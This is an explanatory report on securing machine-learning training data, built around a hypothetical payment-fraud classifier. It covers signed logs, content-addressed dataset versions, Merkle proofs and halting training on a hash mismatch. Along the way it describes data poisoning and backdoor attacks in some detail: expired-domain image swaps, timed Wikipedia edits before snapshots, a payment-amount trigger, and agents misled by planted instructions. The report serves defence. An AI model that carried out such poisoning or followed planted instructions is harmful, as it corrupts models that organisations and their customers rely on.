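# Protecting machine learning training data: access logs, dataset versions and checks that halt training

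## Training data pipelines and the ways their data can be altered

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples, called its training data. A spam filter learns from emails that people have marked as spam or wanted mail, and a fraud detector learns from past payments. The computation that turns these examples into a model is called a training run. Because the model learns from this data, anyone who can change the data can change the model's decisions. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, dates the first known attack of this kind to 2006, when researchers used false network traffic to mislead a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms.

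Organisations that train models protect the data with three kinds of control. They log who reads or changes it, in a form that exposes later edits to the log. They fix each dataset as a named version that nobody can alter without detection. They also run statistical checks on new data and stop training if the data looks wrong. The main official statement of these controls is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued in May 2025 with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in daily operations, including defence contractors, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The agencies recommend a signed record of data changes that allows additions but no edits, and they tell organisations to abort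 a training run if the database behind it fails its certificate check.

### The example used throughout

Consider a hypothetical payment company with a classifier, which is a model that sorts its inputs into categories. This one marks each card payment as fraudulent or legitimate. The company retrains it every week on 1,000,000 records of past payments. Each week a data batch of 10,000 new records enters the training set and the oldest 10,000 leave, so the total stays the same. (Machine learning engineers also use "batch" for the small group of examples that a program processes in one training step. Here it always means the new data added between two training runs.)

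Each record is labeled fraudulent or legitimate and has a set of features, which are the measured properties the model uses to predict the label. The company monitors 20 numerical features, such as the transaction amount, the hour of the day and the distance between the shop and the cardholder's home.

Each weekly batch contains 10,000 records, makes up 1% of the training set and stays in it for 100 weeks. Someone who controls 100 records in one batch controls 1% of that batch and 0.01% of the training set. If they control 100 records in every batch, their share of the training set reaches 1% after 100 weeks.

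### From collection to the training run

A training data pipeline collects, cleans, labels and stores data, then delivers it to a training run. Different people and programs can alter the data at each step, and many of them are outside the organisation that trains the model.

Collection is the stage that depends most on outsiders. The payment company receives records from merchants and might buy a list of stolen card numbers from a data supplier. A company that trains a language model also gathers text from the web, where whoever controls a page can change its content. That includes anyone who has bought an expired domain that a dataset still points to. Outsiders often change data without meaning harm. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) describe a vendor that alters its cleaning procedure and a source system whose fields change meaning after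 a migration. The receiving pipeline registers no new version in either case, so the change goes unnoticed unless the pipeline recorded the state of the source when it took the data.

Ordinary users can alter the data too, without access to the company's systems. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from a non-profit foundation for software security, describes fake accounts that post favourable reviews so that a recommendation model will promote a product. Similarly, a criminal can make a long series of small, honest card purchases, each of which is correctly recorded as legitimate in the payment company's training data.

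The settings of the collection software matter as much as the sources. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a new routing rule or retry policy can change what a dataset contains even if the sources and training code stay the same. If an engineer at the payment company redirects one region's payments to another data store, they remove that region from the training data without editing any records.

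Automated jobs then clean the data by filtering out broken records, removing duplicates and putting values into a common format. The engineers who write these jobs can change the data, and so can the people who maintain the outside software that the jobs load. Cesarano and Monperrus examined 48 open-source projects that together cover an AI system from data collection to live use, and found that they depend on 11,508 packages. Only some of those packages touch training data, but an organisation would have to trace them to know which. OWASP adds that data scientists install further packages in their notebooks, which are interactive documents for writing and running code, and that the usual scans of outside software typically miss these packages.

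At the labelling step, human annotators, automated systems or both attach the answers the model should learn. Many organisations hire contractors for this work. A contractor can mislabel the records they are assigned, but anyone who can edit the labelling instructions, or the rule for settling disagreements between annotators, can change thousands of labels at once. Controlling the labels helps an attacker but is not essential. NIST describes "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker supplies examples and somebody else labels them. In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit a file to a shared collection, and antivirus software then labels it.

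The data then goes into storage, where staff with write access and database administrators can change it. An intruder who breaks into the database or the connection to it can also change the data. OWASP recommends separate environments with separate access rights. For example, an application engineer may need to read the training data but have no reason to change it.

The last stage is delivery, when the training run loads a particular version of the dataset. A person who can edit the run's configuration can make it load a different version without changing the approved one. Many organisations also feed a deployed model's logs back into collection, which makes the pipeline a loop. If the payment company's investigators review only the payments that the classifier marked as suspicious, the classifier's mistakes affect next year's labels.

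### Stolen accounts, automated jobs and AI agents

Some attackers alter data using someone else's access. Early in 2026, attackers published a malicious release of LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, the release sent the attackers cloud credentials and other access keys from the machines that installed it. One victim was Mercor, a company that supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* reports that Mercor described itself as "one of thousands" affected by the attack. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that a spokesperson confirmed Meta had paused its work with Mercor while Meta investigated.

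Both reports describe theft, and neither mentions altered training data. But a credential that lets an intruder copy a dataset may also let the intruder write to it, depending on its permissions, and the log will then show the name of the account's rightful owner.

Automated jobs also hold credentials. The definition of data integrity that NSA quotes covers unexpected changes "by a person or NPE" (non-person entity), a term that includes scheduled jobs and other software that acts under its own account. It also includes AI agents, which are language models with tools that let them act, for example by browsing the web or running commands on a computer. An agent that cleans data or repairs a broken import job needs write access. It can damage the data by mistake or by following instructions that somebody has planted in the text it processes.

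### Integrity, hashes, signatures and provenance

Data integrity is the property that data has not changed except through authorised, recorded steps. If the payment company approved a batch on Monday and the training run loads exactly those 10,000 records on Friday, the batch has kept its integrity. The property has to hold in storage, during processing and in transit, all of which NIST's glossary entry for *data integrity* covers.

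*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) uses "data integrity" to mean only that data values stay constant. It has separate terms for whether the values are correct ("correctness integrity") and whether their source is trustworthy ("source integrity"). If a merchant reports a 400-dollar payment as 40 dollars, the record is false, but it keeps its data integrity as long as the amount stays at 40. Shirey also notes that a data integrity service can only detect and report changes. Preventing all changes would require an error-free system to which no malicious user had access.

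The basic tool for detecting changes is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters whatever the size of the file. If someone changes one amount in the batch from 40.00 to 41.00, the recomputed hash will not match the old one. Simpler checks exist, but they easily miss changes. Shirey gives the example of the parity bit, which records only whether a message contains an odd or even number of ones, so it detects a change to one bit but misses a change to two. Cryptographers design hashes so that nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same fingerprint. However, a hash does not protect against an intruder who can replace both the file and the stored hash.

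A digital signature closes that gap. The signer computes it from the file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this private key produced the signature and that the file has not changed since. At the payment company, a data engineer signs each batch on approval, and the training job rejects any batch whose signature does not verify. However, the signature identifies only a key, and the link between the key and a person depends on convention and careful handling. Shirey therefore requires that only the signer control the key. If that control is lost, as Cesarano and Monperrus describe, attackers who take over an automated build system, the software that assembles and publishes programs, can insert malicious code and still obtain valid signatures, because the legitimate system does the signing.

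Provenance is the record of where data came from and what has happened to it since. The record for one payment might show that it arrived from merchant feed A on 3 March, passed through version 12 of the cleaning job and was labelled by contractor 31. If a fault turns up later, the company can use these records to find every other payment that took the same route. The record does not prove that the payment was what the merchant claimed. A related technique binds such a record to a media file, and NSA quotes a warning that this record alone cannot establish whether the content is "true".

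### Poisoning, backdoors and distribution shift

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. An insider at the payment company who relabels 500 fraudulent payments as legitimate has poisoned the dataset. OWASP distinguishes sabotage, which spoils a model's results on regular inputs and which it considers relatively easy to detect, from planting a backdoor.

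A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the first published example, from 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The resulting model assigned that class to any image with the patch. OWASP suggests that the trigger for a fraud detector could be a payment amount. Suppose an attacker plants records that train the classifier to pass every payment of exactly 73.19 dollars. The company's tests on ordinary payments will rarely include that amount, so the measured accuracy does not change. The attacker must also be able to present the trigger to the finished model, which in this case only requires making a purchase for that amount.

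NIST considers poisoning hard to carry out because the attacker needs some control over training, and it lists only a few documented cases. Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay in 2016 after users poisoned it in less than 24 hours of conversation. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to retrain its spam filter in their favour. Somebody also submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, and the malware service VirusTotal began to misclassify that family. In all three cases, the operators kept updating their models on newly received data, so the attackers did not have to break into a training database. The payment company's weekly retraining is open to the same kind of attack, though at a slower pace.

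Distribution shift, or data drift, is a change in the statistical make-up of data, whatever its cause. NSA's simplest example is a field whose unit changes from miles to kilometres. If this happened to the distance feature, and the average distance had been 5 miles, the average in the new batch would jump to about 8, a rise of 61%. The average across the full training set would move only from 5.00 to 5.03, so the company compares the batch by itself with reference data, which is earlier data it has reason to trust. Real events, such as a holiday or a new kind of fraud, also cause shifts, and a model that never learned from them would get steadily worse.

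### What each control can establish

The company compares hashes to learn whether data has changed since somebody approved it, uses logs and signatures to identify the account or key behind a change, and runs statistical checks to see whether a new batch looks like the data it expected. These checks don't establish whether the data is harmful, because harmful data can pass them and harmless data can fail them, as these four invented events show.

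| Event at the payment company | Changed since approval? | Who changed it, according to the log? | Looks as expected? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier switches from miles to kilometres before delivery | No | Nobody; the usual import job added it | No | Yes, by accident |
| Holiday shopping raises the amounts | No | Nobody; the usual import job added it | No | No |
| A thief with an engineer's account relabels 50 approved records | Yes | The engineer | Probably | Yes |
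| Criminals build up a history of ordinary purchases to mislead the classifier | No | Nobody; the usual import job added it | Yes | Yes |

The criminals' purchases pass every control because the records are authentic, arrive through the approved channel and resemble the payments around them. Better logs or hashes would not help. Closer study of the data might, but Khaddaj and colleagues, whose result NIST summarises, showed that without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. A classifier that passes every payment of 73.19 dollars may have learned this from planted records or from a popular subscription at that price. If the company is willing to assume that a backdoor would be the strongest pattern in the data, it can search for the records responsible using the method that Khaddaj and colleagues built on that assumption.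 Otherwise it has to check outside the dataset whether anyone sells such a subscription.

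## Checking data before it enters the pipeline

A bad record can stay in the payment company's training set for 100 weeks, so the company checks each delivery before letting it in. NSA tells organisations to verify outside data as far as they can before they take it in, and to sign the dataset at that point. At the payment company, the procedure has five steps:

1. Identify the source. The company keeps a list of approved suppliers, with the address from which each one delivers and the public key with which it signs. It gets the key by a separate route, such as the contract, in case an intruder controls the supplier's download page.
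2. Check the signature or the published hash. The import job recomputes the hash of the delivered file and compares it with the supplier's value. If the two differ, the job rejects the file.
3. Record provenance. The job writes down the supplier, the time of delivery, the file's hash and the result of the check.
4. Hold the file in quarantine, a storage area that training jobs cannot read. Staff inspect the file there and run statistical checks on it.
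5. Approve it. Someone other than the person who ordered the data signs the batch, and a job copies it into the training store. The job recomputes the hash just before copying, so that nobody can swap the file between inspection and approval.

The NSA advises against storing suspicious data, so the company should delete what it rejects. The NSA also suggests that buyers ask for a formal certificate that a dataset is free of known compromised data, but a supplier can honestly sign one and still pass on poisoned records that nobody has found yet.

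### Links whose contents change

The second step requires a published hash, and for years most large image datasets came without one. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied ten datasets that list image addresses, each with a caption or a name. The maintainers leave out the images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so each user downloads them separately, perhaps years later. By then some domains have expired, and anyone who buys one can serve a different picture at the old address. The researchers call this split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address.

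To measure the risk, the researchers looked up every domain in the ten datasets from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, checked whether a registrar was offering it for sale, and ranked the domains by images per dollar. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 of 408 million images. The paper's figures for $1,000 differ. Its text gives 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset, while its table, which also covers three datasets from 2023, gives minimum shares between 0.01% and 0.61%. A dataset can be exposed from the day it is released. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and by its release $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images.

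Changing such small shares of a dataset can be enough to make a model err. The researchers trained an image model on a local copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, for each picture they wanted the model to get wrong. They left the captions alone, because a domain buyer cannot edit them, and replaced only images from domains that would have cost $1,000 or less in total. In separate tests, they got the model to assign a wrong label to 60% of the chosen pictures and got a safety filter to flag about 90% of the chosen harmless pictures as obscene.

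They also bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests that arrived, without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, but they found no evidence that anyone had done so. They searched two of the datasets for domains that had new owners and now served different images, and the one clear match belonged to a domain trader showing advertisements.

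A hash check stops this attack if the maintainer computed the hash before the image changed. The maintainer publishes a hash of each image beside its link, and the download program discards any file whose hash does not match. The maintainers of CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B added SHA-256 hashes of their images after the researchers contacted them. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

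A published hash protects only the users who check it. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes, but Carlini and colleagues examined six popular download scripts for each and found that only one per dataset verified them. They therefore added a check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. The check is off by default in version 1.45.0, according to the manual reproduced on Socket's *img2dataset* catalogue page. An organisation that relies on this check should confirm that its import job turns it on, and test the job with a deliberately altered file.

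The date a hash was computed also matters. LAION (2024), the non-profit behind the LAION datasets, reports that it computed the hashes for LAION-5B in March 2023, in response to the study by Carlini and colleagues. The dataset uses web data collected up to September 2022. If somebody replaced an image between its collection and March 2023, the hash matches the replacement, and every later check will accept it.

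A hash match at download does not show that an image is harmless, because an illegal image that has not changed since March 2023 will also match. In 2024, LAION compared its hashes with lists of known child abuse images from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, many of which were probably dead by then. The hashes allowed LAION to find these images without opening any of them.

### Harmless files that fail the check

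A cryptographic hash changes when a website resizes, crops or re-encodes a picture, even if a person would see no difference. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect on CC3M, for which they had the original files from 2018. Of its 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Rejecting every image whose hash had changed would discard 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still available. Almost all of them were presumably harmless, since the researchers searched the same dataset and found no attack.

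One alternative is a perceptual hash, a fingerprint based on how an image looks, so a resized copy still matches. The COYO-700M dataset includes perceptual hashes. Checking images this way keeps more of the data but offers little protection, because an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

This drawback was part of a dispute over how much the study had shown. Its conference reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked such protection, and that maintainers had a reason to avoid strict checks. LAION-400M's maintainers made their hashes optional because, in the researchers' words, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one."

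The payment company does not face this choice with its merchant feeds, because nobody has a good reason to re-encode a file of payments between the merchant and the company. A mismatch therefore means a broken transfer or tampering, and if the company rejects the file, the merchant only has to send it again. An organisation that uses images from the web can deal with mismatches once by downloading the files, checking them, and keeping its own copy for later training runs, provided it has the storage and the legal right to do so.

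### Snapshots that capture a bad edit

Some datasets come as complete files, which removes the problem of changing links. Wikipedia publishes a copy of all its articles twice a month, and many language datasets draw on these snapshots. Volunteers usually revert vandalism quickly, but a snapshot keeps whatever an article said when it was copied. An attacker who knows when an article will be copied can edit it just before then, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning poisoning.

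The researchers found that it is easy to predict when a snapshot will copy a given article. The copying jobs work through the articles in order of their ID numbers, at nearly the same speed for each snapshot, and Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, publishes the starting time. A job that reached an article nine hours after starting last time will reach it after about nine hours this time. The researchers worked out the earlier times by checking which edits in the public edit history had made it into the snapshot and which had come too late. Most of their predictions for the next snapshot were correct to within about 30 minutes.

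The attacker then has to edit late enough to leave volunteers little time to revert the change, but early enough for it to be included in the snapshot. From 18 months of edit records, the researchers estimated that about 32% of reversions take more than an hour. They combined the two sets of timings and calculated that if an attacker edited every article once at the best moment, 6.5% of the edits would end up in the snapshot. For 35 Wikipedias in other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

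The researchers calculated these figures without making any edits. NSA repeats the English figure as "as much as 6.5%", but it is based on cautious assumptions, including a single attempt per article. An attacker who kept trying on a few chosen articles could succeed more often on those. An attack on millions of articles is unlikely, because it would run into Wikipedia's bans and limits on editing speed.

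A hash check does not detect a malicious edit made to Wikipedia before a snapshot is taken. Wikipedia computes the hash from the snapshot that already contains the edit, so the user's copy matches. The remedy is to force the attacker to keep the edit in place for longer. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order, or hold each snapshot for a while and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. They estimate that extending the time for corrections from five minutes to one day would raise the share of malicious edits that moderators catch from 50% to 90%.

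Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper was published. In May 2025, the NSA recommended the same two remedies and still described the snapshots as happening at known times.

A company that uses Wikipedia can apply the second remedy itself during quarantine. It holds the snapshot for a few days, then checks the public edit history and removes text that trusted editors have since reverted. It should ignore reversions by unknown accounts, because an attacker could use those to delete good text. The delay helps little with articles that few people watch or edits that look correct to a human reader.

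Labels on payment data also become more accurate with time. A purchase that looks legitimate at first may turn out to be fraudulent when the cardholder reads the monthly statement. If the company holds each batch for six weeks, it will train on fewer wrong labels, but its classifier will learn about new kinds of fraud six weeks later.

### Freshly crawled pages

Both remedies work only if somebody has reviewed the data, either when compiling a list of links or when correcting an article. When a crawler has just fetched a page from the open web, no trusted hash exists because nobody approved an earlier version. Comparing the page with an older copy does not show whether someone has tampered with it, because honest owners also rewrite their pages completely.

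For this case, the NSA and Carlini and colleagues suggest checking that sources agree. A developer might accept an image with its caption only if the same pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. Neither says how many websites to require or reports testing the rule. Carlini and colleagues add that a workable version depends on how the training process selects and merges web content.

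Suppose the payment company crawls the web for reports of fraudulent online shops and accepts a report once five sites carry it. If a domain costs $10 a year, a criminal needs $50 to get a false report about a competitor accepted. The company can raise the price by counting only sites that have existed for several years, although the criminal may still be able to buy expired domains with a long history. If four sites copy their lists from a fifth, the attacker only has to plant one false report to meet the threshold, so the company should count independent sources instead of pages. The threshold also delays true reports, because a new fraudulent shop may appear on only one site at first.

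NSA's fallback is stricter. It recommends that organisations without the resources to examine web-crawled datasets avoid them until some system for establishing trust exists.

### Signed records of origin

Several groups have tried to build such a system from signed metadata, which is information about a file that its creator signs and distributes with it. The best-known format is the content credential, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards group. Under C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, the creator of a training dataset puts the dataset's hash into a signed record. Text and binary dataset files usually have no place for this record, so it goes into a separate "sidecar" file. For a dataset of many files, the record lists their addresses and hashes.

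C2PA also recommends credentials for how a developer divides the data into training and test sets. Someone who changes that division or the order of the training examples can affect the model without altering any individual record.

In 2021, Stokes, England and Kane at Microsoft proposed a similar system, called VAMP, in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*. The dataset's creator hashes the data and the labels, then signs a record of the hashes with a key that a certificate links to the creator's identity. Before training, the user verifies the signature and recomputes the hashes. The record for a derived dataset points to the record for the dataset it came from, so a user can trace it back to the original source. VAMP also enters each record in a public ledger that preserves the order of publication. A signature alone would not establish that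 order, because a dishonest signer can set their computer's clock to any date.

Like any signature, the records in both systems identify a key and reveal only changes made after the creator signs. If a merchant labels 200 fraudulent payments as legitimate and then signs the file, the signature and ledger entry are valid and the hashes match. To find the false labels, the company needs a second source of information about the same payments, such as disputes that cardholders filed with their banks.

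## Fixing each dataset version so that changes show

After a batch passes quarantine, anyone with write access to the payment company's training store could still change it. The company therefore uses content addressing, which derives each weekly dataset version's name from its contents. If someone alters a record, the name no longer matches the contents.

### A name computed from the contents

The company keeps each batch in its own file, so the 1,000,000 records fill 100 files. Each week it creates a new dataset version in five steps:

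1. A program computes the SHA-256 hash of every file. It includes the 99 older files, because someone may have altered them since last week.
2. The program writes a manifest, which is a text file that lists the name, size and hash of each file in the version.
3. It hashes the manifest. The result becomes the version's name. A change to any file changes a line of the manifest, and with it the manifest's hash.
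4. The person who approves the version signs the manifest.
5. An engineer puts the manifest's hash into the configuration of the training job. The job fetches the manifest, checks its hash and signature, recomputes the hash of each file, and starts only if everything matches.

The program has to write the manifest the same way every time. If it sorted the files by date one week and by name the next, identical data would produce two different hashes, and staff would learn to ignore mismatches.

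The fifth step, version pinning, replaces a movable label such as "latest" with a fixed version. Anyone who can move the label can switch the training data without editing any files. After a fault, an old configuration that specifies "latest" also doesn't show which data the model was trained on.

If an engineer edits the configuration to load a different version, the signature check allows only approved versions, but these include old ones. If the company withdrew its March version after finding poisoned records in it, the signature on that version would still be valid, so the job also needs to check a list of withdrawn versions. If the job checks the files in shared storage and then reads them again to train, someone can swap them in between. To prevent this, the job should copy the files to a disk that no other account can write to, hash the copies and train on those.

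### Proving one record with a Merkle tree

Suppose an auditor asks whether a disputed payment was in the dataset version used to train a particular model. With only a manifest, the company would have to hand over the whole batch file, including 9,999 other payments, so that the auditor could recompute its hash. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records individually and then combining the hashes in pairs.

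With four records, the company builds the tree as follows:

- It hashes each record, which gives h1, h2, h3 and h4.
- It joins h1 to h2 and hashes the result, which gives h12. In the same way, h3 and h4 give h34.
- It joins h12 to h34 and hashes the result. This top hash is the root, which the approver signs.

To prove that record 3 belongs to the version, the company sends the auditor record 3, h4 and h12. The auditor hashes the record to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with the signed root. If anyone had changed record 3, the result would not match the root. The auditor sees only hashes of the other three payments.

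The proof for a dataset of four records needs two hashes, and each doubling of the dataset adds one more. Twenty hashes are enough for 1,048,576 records, which covers the company's 1,000,000. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is 640 bytes long. A list of all the record hashes would take up 32 megabytes.

The company can build a separate tree for each batch and a small tree over the 100 batch roots. Only one batch changes each week, so the company then builds only one new batch tree a week. A proof grows to 21 hashes, because a batch tree has 14 levels and the upper tree has 7.

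The tree also helps the company find a change. If the recomputed root is wrong, it compares the recomputed tree with a trusted copy of the old one, starting at the top and following the branch that differs until it reaches the altered record. Proving that a record was absent is harder. The company has to sort the records, for example by payment number, and show that the records just before and after the missing number are next to each other in the tree.

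### What versioning tools keep and delete

Most teams use existing software to manage versions. DVC (Data Version Control) is an open-source tool that works alongside Git, which developers use to track changes to code. According to a guide to DVC's *data versioning*, the tool moves or links each file's contents into a cache, at a location derived from the file's hash. For a directory, it also writes a list of the hashes of the files inside, much like a manifest. If a user turns caching off for a file, DVC tracks its hash without keeping a copy.

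DVC's hash is a weakness because, according to its documentation, DVC currently supports only MD5. Researchers have known since 2004 how to construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. A dishonest supplier could prepare a harmless file and a poisoned one with the same hash, get the harmless file approved and later replace it with the poisoned one. An intruder who had no part in making the original file has no practical way to make a poisoned file that matches it. If the company wants protection against its suppliers as well, it should keep its own signed manifest of SHA-256 hashes.

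lakeFS manages versions of data in an object store, which is a storage service that holds each file under an address. The files stay in the store, and lakeFS manages pointers to them. Each saved version, or commit, refers to an index of these pointers. Kesarwani, in *Git for Data*, describes an index split into pieces of 1 to 8 megabytes, each of which lakeFS finds by its hash and never alters. A new commit reuses the pieces that have not changed. One design aim of lakeFS was that changing one object in a billion should not require a full new snapshot.

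The payment company also saves storage when its dataset versions share unchanged files. A year of complete weekly copies would hold 52 million records. With sharing, the company stores the first million records and then 10,000 more each week, for a total of 1.51 million.

The lakeFS documentation guarantees that a commit shows the data exactly as it was when the user saved it. That guarantee depends on the underlying object store. lakeFS's *concrete graveler committing data to pebbledb sstables* describes an index that holds each object's address and some metadata. If a storage administrator bypasses lakeFS and overwrites the file at that address, the index and its hashes stay the same. The training job will detect the change only if it hashes the file's contents.

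Table formats such as Delta Lake and Apache Iceberg store a table as data files plus metadata that lists which files belong to each version. An update writes new files and leaves the old ones in place for a while, so users can still query earlier versions. VACUUM in Delta Lake and expire_snapshots in Iceberg later delete old files to save space, and DVC and lakeFS also have clean-up functions. A routine clean-up can destroy the version that an investigator needs, and so can anyone with permission to delete files from the underlying storage. The company should grant permission to delete separately from permission to write, and set a retention period longer than the life of the models. Many cloud stores also offer a retention lock, which stops even administrators from deleting a file before a chosen date.

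### Administrators who can rewrite history

None of these tools protects the data from someone who controls the entire version history. If a database administrator relabels 50 fraudulent payments as legitimate and replaces the old hashes and manifests with ones that match the altered data, the false labels appear to have been there from the start.

The company can detect this only if an earlier manifest hash or root is stored where the administrator cannot change it. The company can sign each weekly hash with a key that the administrator cannot use, send the hash to an outside auditor, or write it to a tamper-evident log. A year of weekly hashes takes up only 1,664 bytes.

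The NSA recommends that organisations sign the original data and that whoever revises it sign the revision. If someone resizes or crops an image and keeps the result, the new image becomes a separate entry with a note of the change, and the original stays. At the payment company, a corrected label would likewise become a new signed entry. The administrator's 50 false labels would then need someone's signature, and a missing signature would reveal the change.

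### Labels, code, order and random seed

A training run depends on more than the records, so a fixed version has to cover several other inputs:

- **Labels.** Teams often keep labels in a separate file. If the manifest covers only the payments, anyone with access to the label file can turn fraud into legitimate business without causing a mismatch.
- **Filtering code.** A new rule that drops payments under 5 dollars would remove the small test purchases that criminals make with stolen cards. The manifest needs the hash of the cleaning code and the versions of the packages it loads.
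- **Mixing proportions.** Fraud is rare, so the training job might use each fraud record ten times. If someone changes that setting from ten to one, the classifier will see far less fraud although the stored data is the same.
- **Data order.** Many training methods adjust the model after each small group of examples, so a different order produces a different model.
- **Random seed.** This number determines the program's random choices, such as how it shuffles the data. The company should fix it before training. Otherwise an insider could try many seeds and keep the model that happens to pass a friend's payments.

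In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) put most of these inputs into one manifest. It includes hashes of the data-processing code, the rules for which examples qualify, the shuffling method, the seed policy and the training settings. It also sets quotas, such as a limit of 5% on medical examples in each pass through the data. They suggest that an outside party record the manifest's hash before training begins, so the developer cannot write a suitable manifest afterwards.

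### Refusing to train after a mismatch

The NSA's rule requires a certificate check each time a training run accesses the database. If the check fails, the training must stop and the organisation must audit the whole database for modifications. The guidance does not define the certificate in detail, but the payment company's signed root would work.

One bad file is enough reason to stop training, because a mismatch can mean that an intruder had write access, and the company cannot assume that they changed only that file. A failing disk or an interrupted copy can also cause a mismatch, so the audit has to establish the cause. The check needs no threshold, because if the manifest and the checking program are correct, any mismatch means that the bytes differ from those that somebody approved.

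Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, built this rule into a pipeline for a model that identifies vehicles by sound. The dataset has about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne. Dahme changed the labels of 48 of them from "truck" to "car", and the model then classified 95.7% of trucks as cars, on average over three training runs. The model's overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

The proposed defence builds a Merkle tree after the pipeline has prepared the recordings for training. For each recording, the program hashes together the recording's identifier, its label, the hash of the sound file and the hash of the processed version. The training program recomputes the tree's root before loading any data and aborts if the result does not match the original. If someone changed one of the 48 labels after the tree was built, the root would change and training would not start.

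Each stage of the pipeline also signs its output, and the next stage checks the signature. Dahme rates the label files and the lists that divide the recordings into training and test sets as highly exposed to label changes, and the raw recordings as much less exposed. A team that protects only its raw recordings would therefore leave the more exposed files unprotected.

Dahme chose the signature method ML-DSA-65, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Records of training data may have to stay reliable for ten years or more, and an attacker who eventually gets a powerful enough quantum computer could forge older types of signature. The NSA also recommends quantum-resistant signatures for training datasets.

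Dahme overstates the case when he concludes that cryptographic checks of this kind are the only reliable defences. The attackers he considers include a compromised labelling contractor, who could deliver the 48 false labels before the program builds the tree, and the root would then match. In his comparison of defences, he also credits a different check, measuring accuracy separately for each class, with catching the changed labels. He gives no figures for the time the cryptographic checks take.

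### Deleting personal data from fixed versions

Permanent versions conflict with privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. Companies also delete old data to limit the damage from a breach. NSA recommends an append-only, signed database only "where feasible" and accepts that organisations may need to delete older material that is no longer relevant.

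The company's file layout makes the conflict worse. Removing one cardholder's payment from a batch file changes the file's hash, so every weekly version that includes that batch, up to 100 of them, will fail its checks.

A Merkle tree over individual records lets the company delete the payment record and still prove that every other record is unchanged, because the deleted record's hash stays in the tree and the root remains the same. The company signs a note giving the date and reason for the deletion, and leaves the record out of future versions.

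The remaining hash can still reveal part of the deleted record. Suppose someone knows every field except the amount, and knows that the amount was under 1,000 dollars. There are only about 100,000 possible amounts, to the cent, so they can use a laptop to hash the record with each one in moments and find the match. To prevent this, the company adds a long random value to each record before hashing it, and deletes that value together with the record.

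Another method is to encrypt each cardholder's records with a separate key and compute the hashes from the encrypted data. Destroying a cardholder's key makes every encrypted copy of their records unreadable, including those in backups, and all the hashes still match. The NSA lists a similar method, cryptographic erasure, for wiping storage drives before reuse. The company still has to find any unencrypted copies, such as those on the training job's working disk. It should take legal advice on whether either method counts as erasure, because regulators may treat a hash or an encrypted record as personal data as long as someone can link it to a person.

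After a deletion, the company can no longer repeat an old training run exactly, which makes later investigations harder. The existing model may also retain what it learned from the deleted payments. A criminal could exploit the deletion process by asking the company to erase the payments that taught the classifier to recognise the fraud. Staff should therefore check each request against the legal exceptions, and two people should approve each deletion.

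### Signed dataset declarations

A manifest identifies the data but does not show which models used it. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format for recording that link. The name stands for Trusted AI Bill of Materials and comes from the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components and helps companies find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects them.

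A TAIBOM declaration for a dataset contains the dataset's hash, source, access time and licence. Further signed records link the dataset to the training code, the configuration and the finished model. If merchant feed A turns out to be poisoned, the company can follow these links to every model trained on it.

Safronov and colleagues, who designed TAIBOM, compare it with the alternatives but report no measurements of its overhead. Model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, contain no way to check the data. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software component lists, can hold the hash of a dataset file, but they don't tie the dataset cryptographically to the trained model. Like any signature, TAIBOM's exposes only changes made after signing, although its designers also present the format as a way to detect poisoning.

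TAIBOM's designers acknowledge that "trusted" does not mean "secure", because a declaration is only as reliable as the data suppliers and the signers. If a signed dataset proves to be poisoned, TAIBOM does not yet have a procedure for cancelling the declarations that depend on it, which the designers have left for later work.

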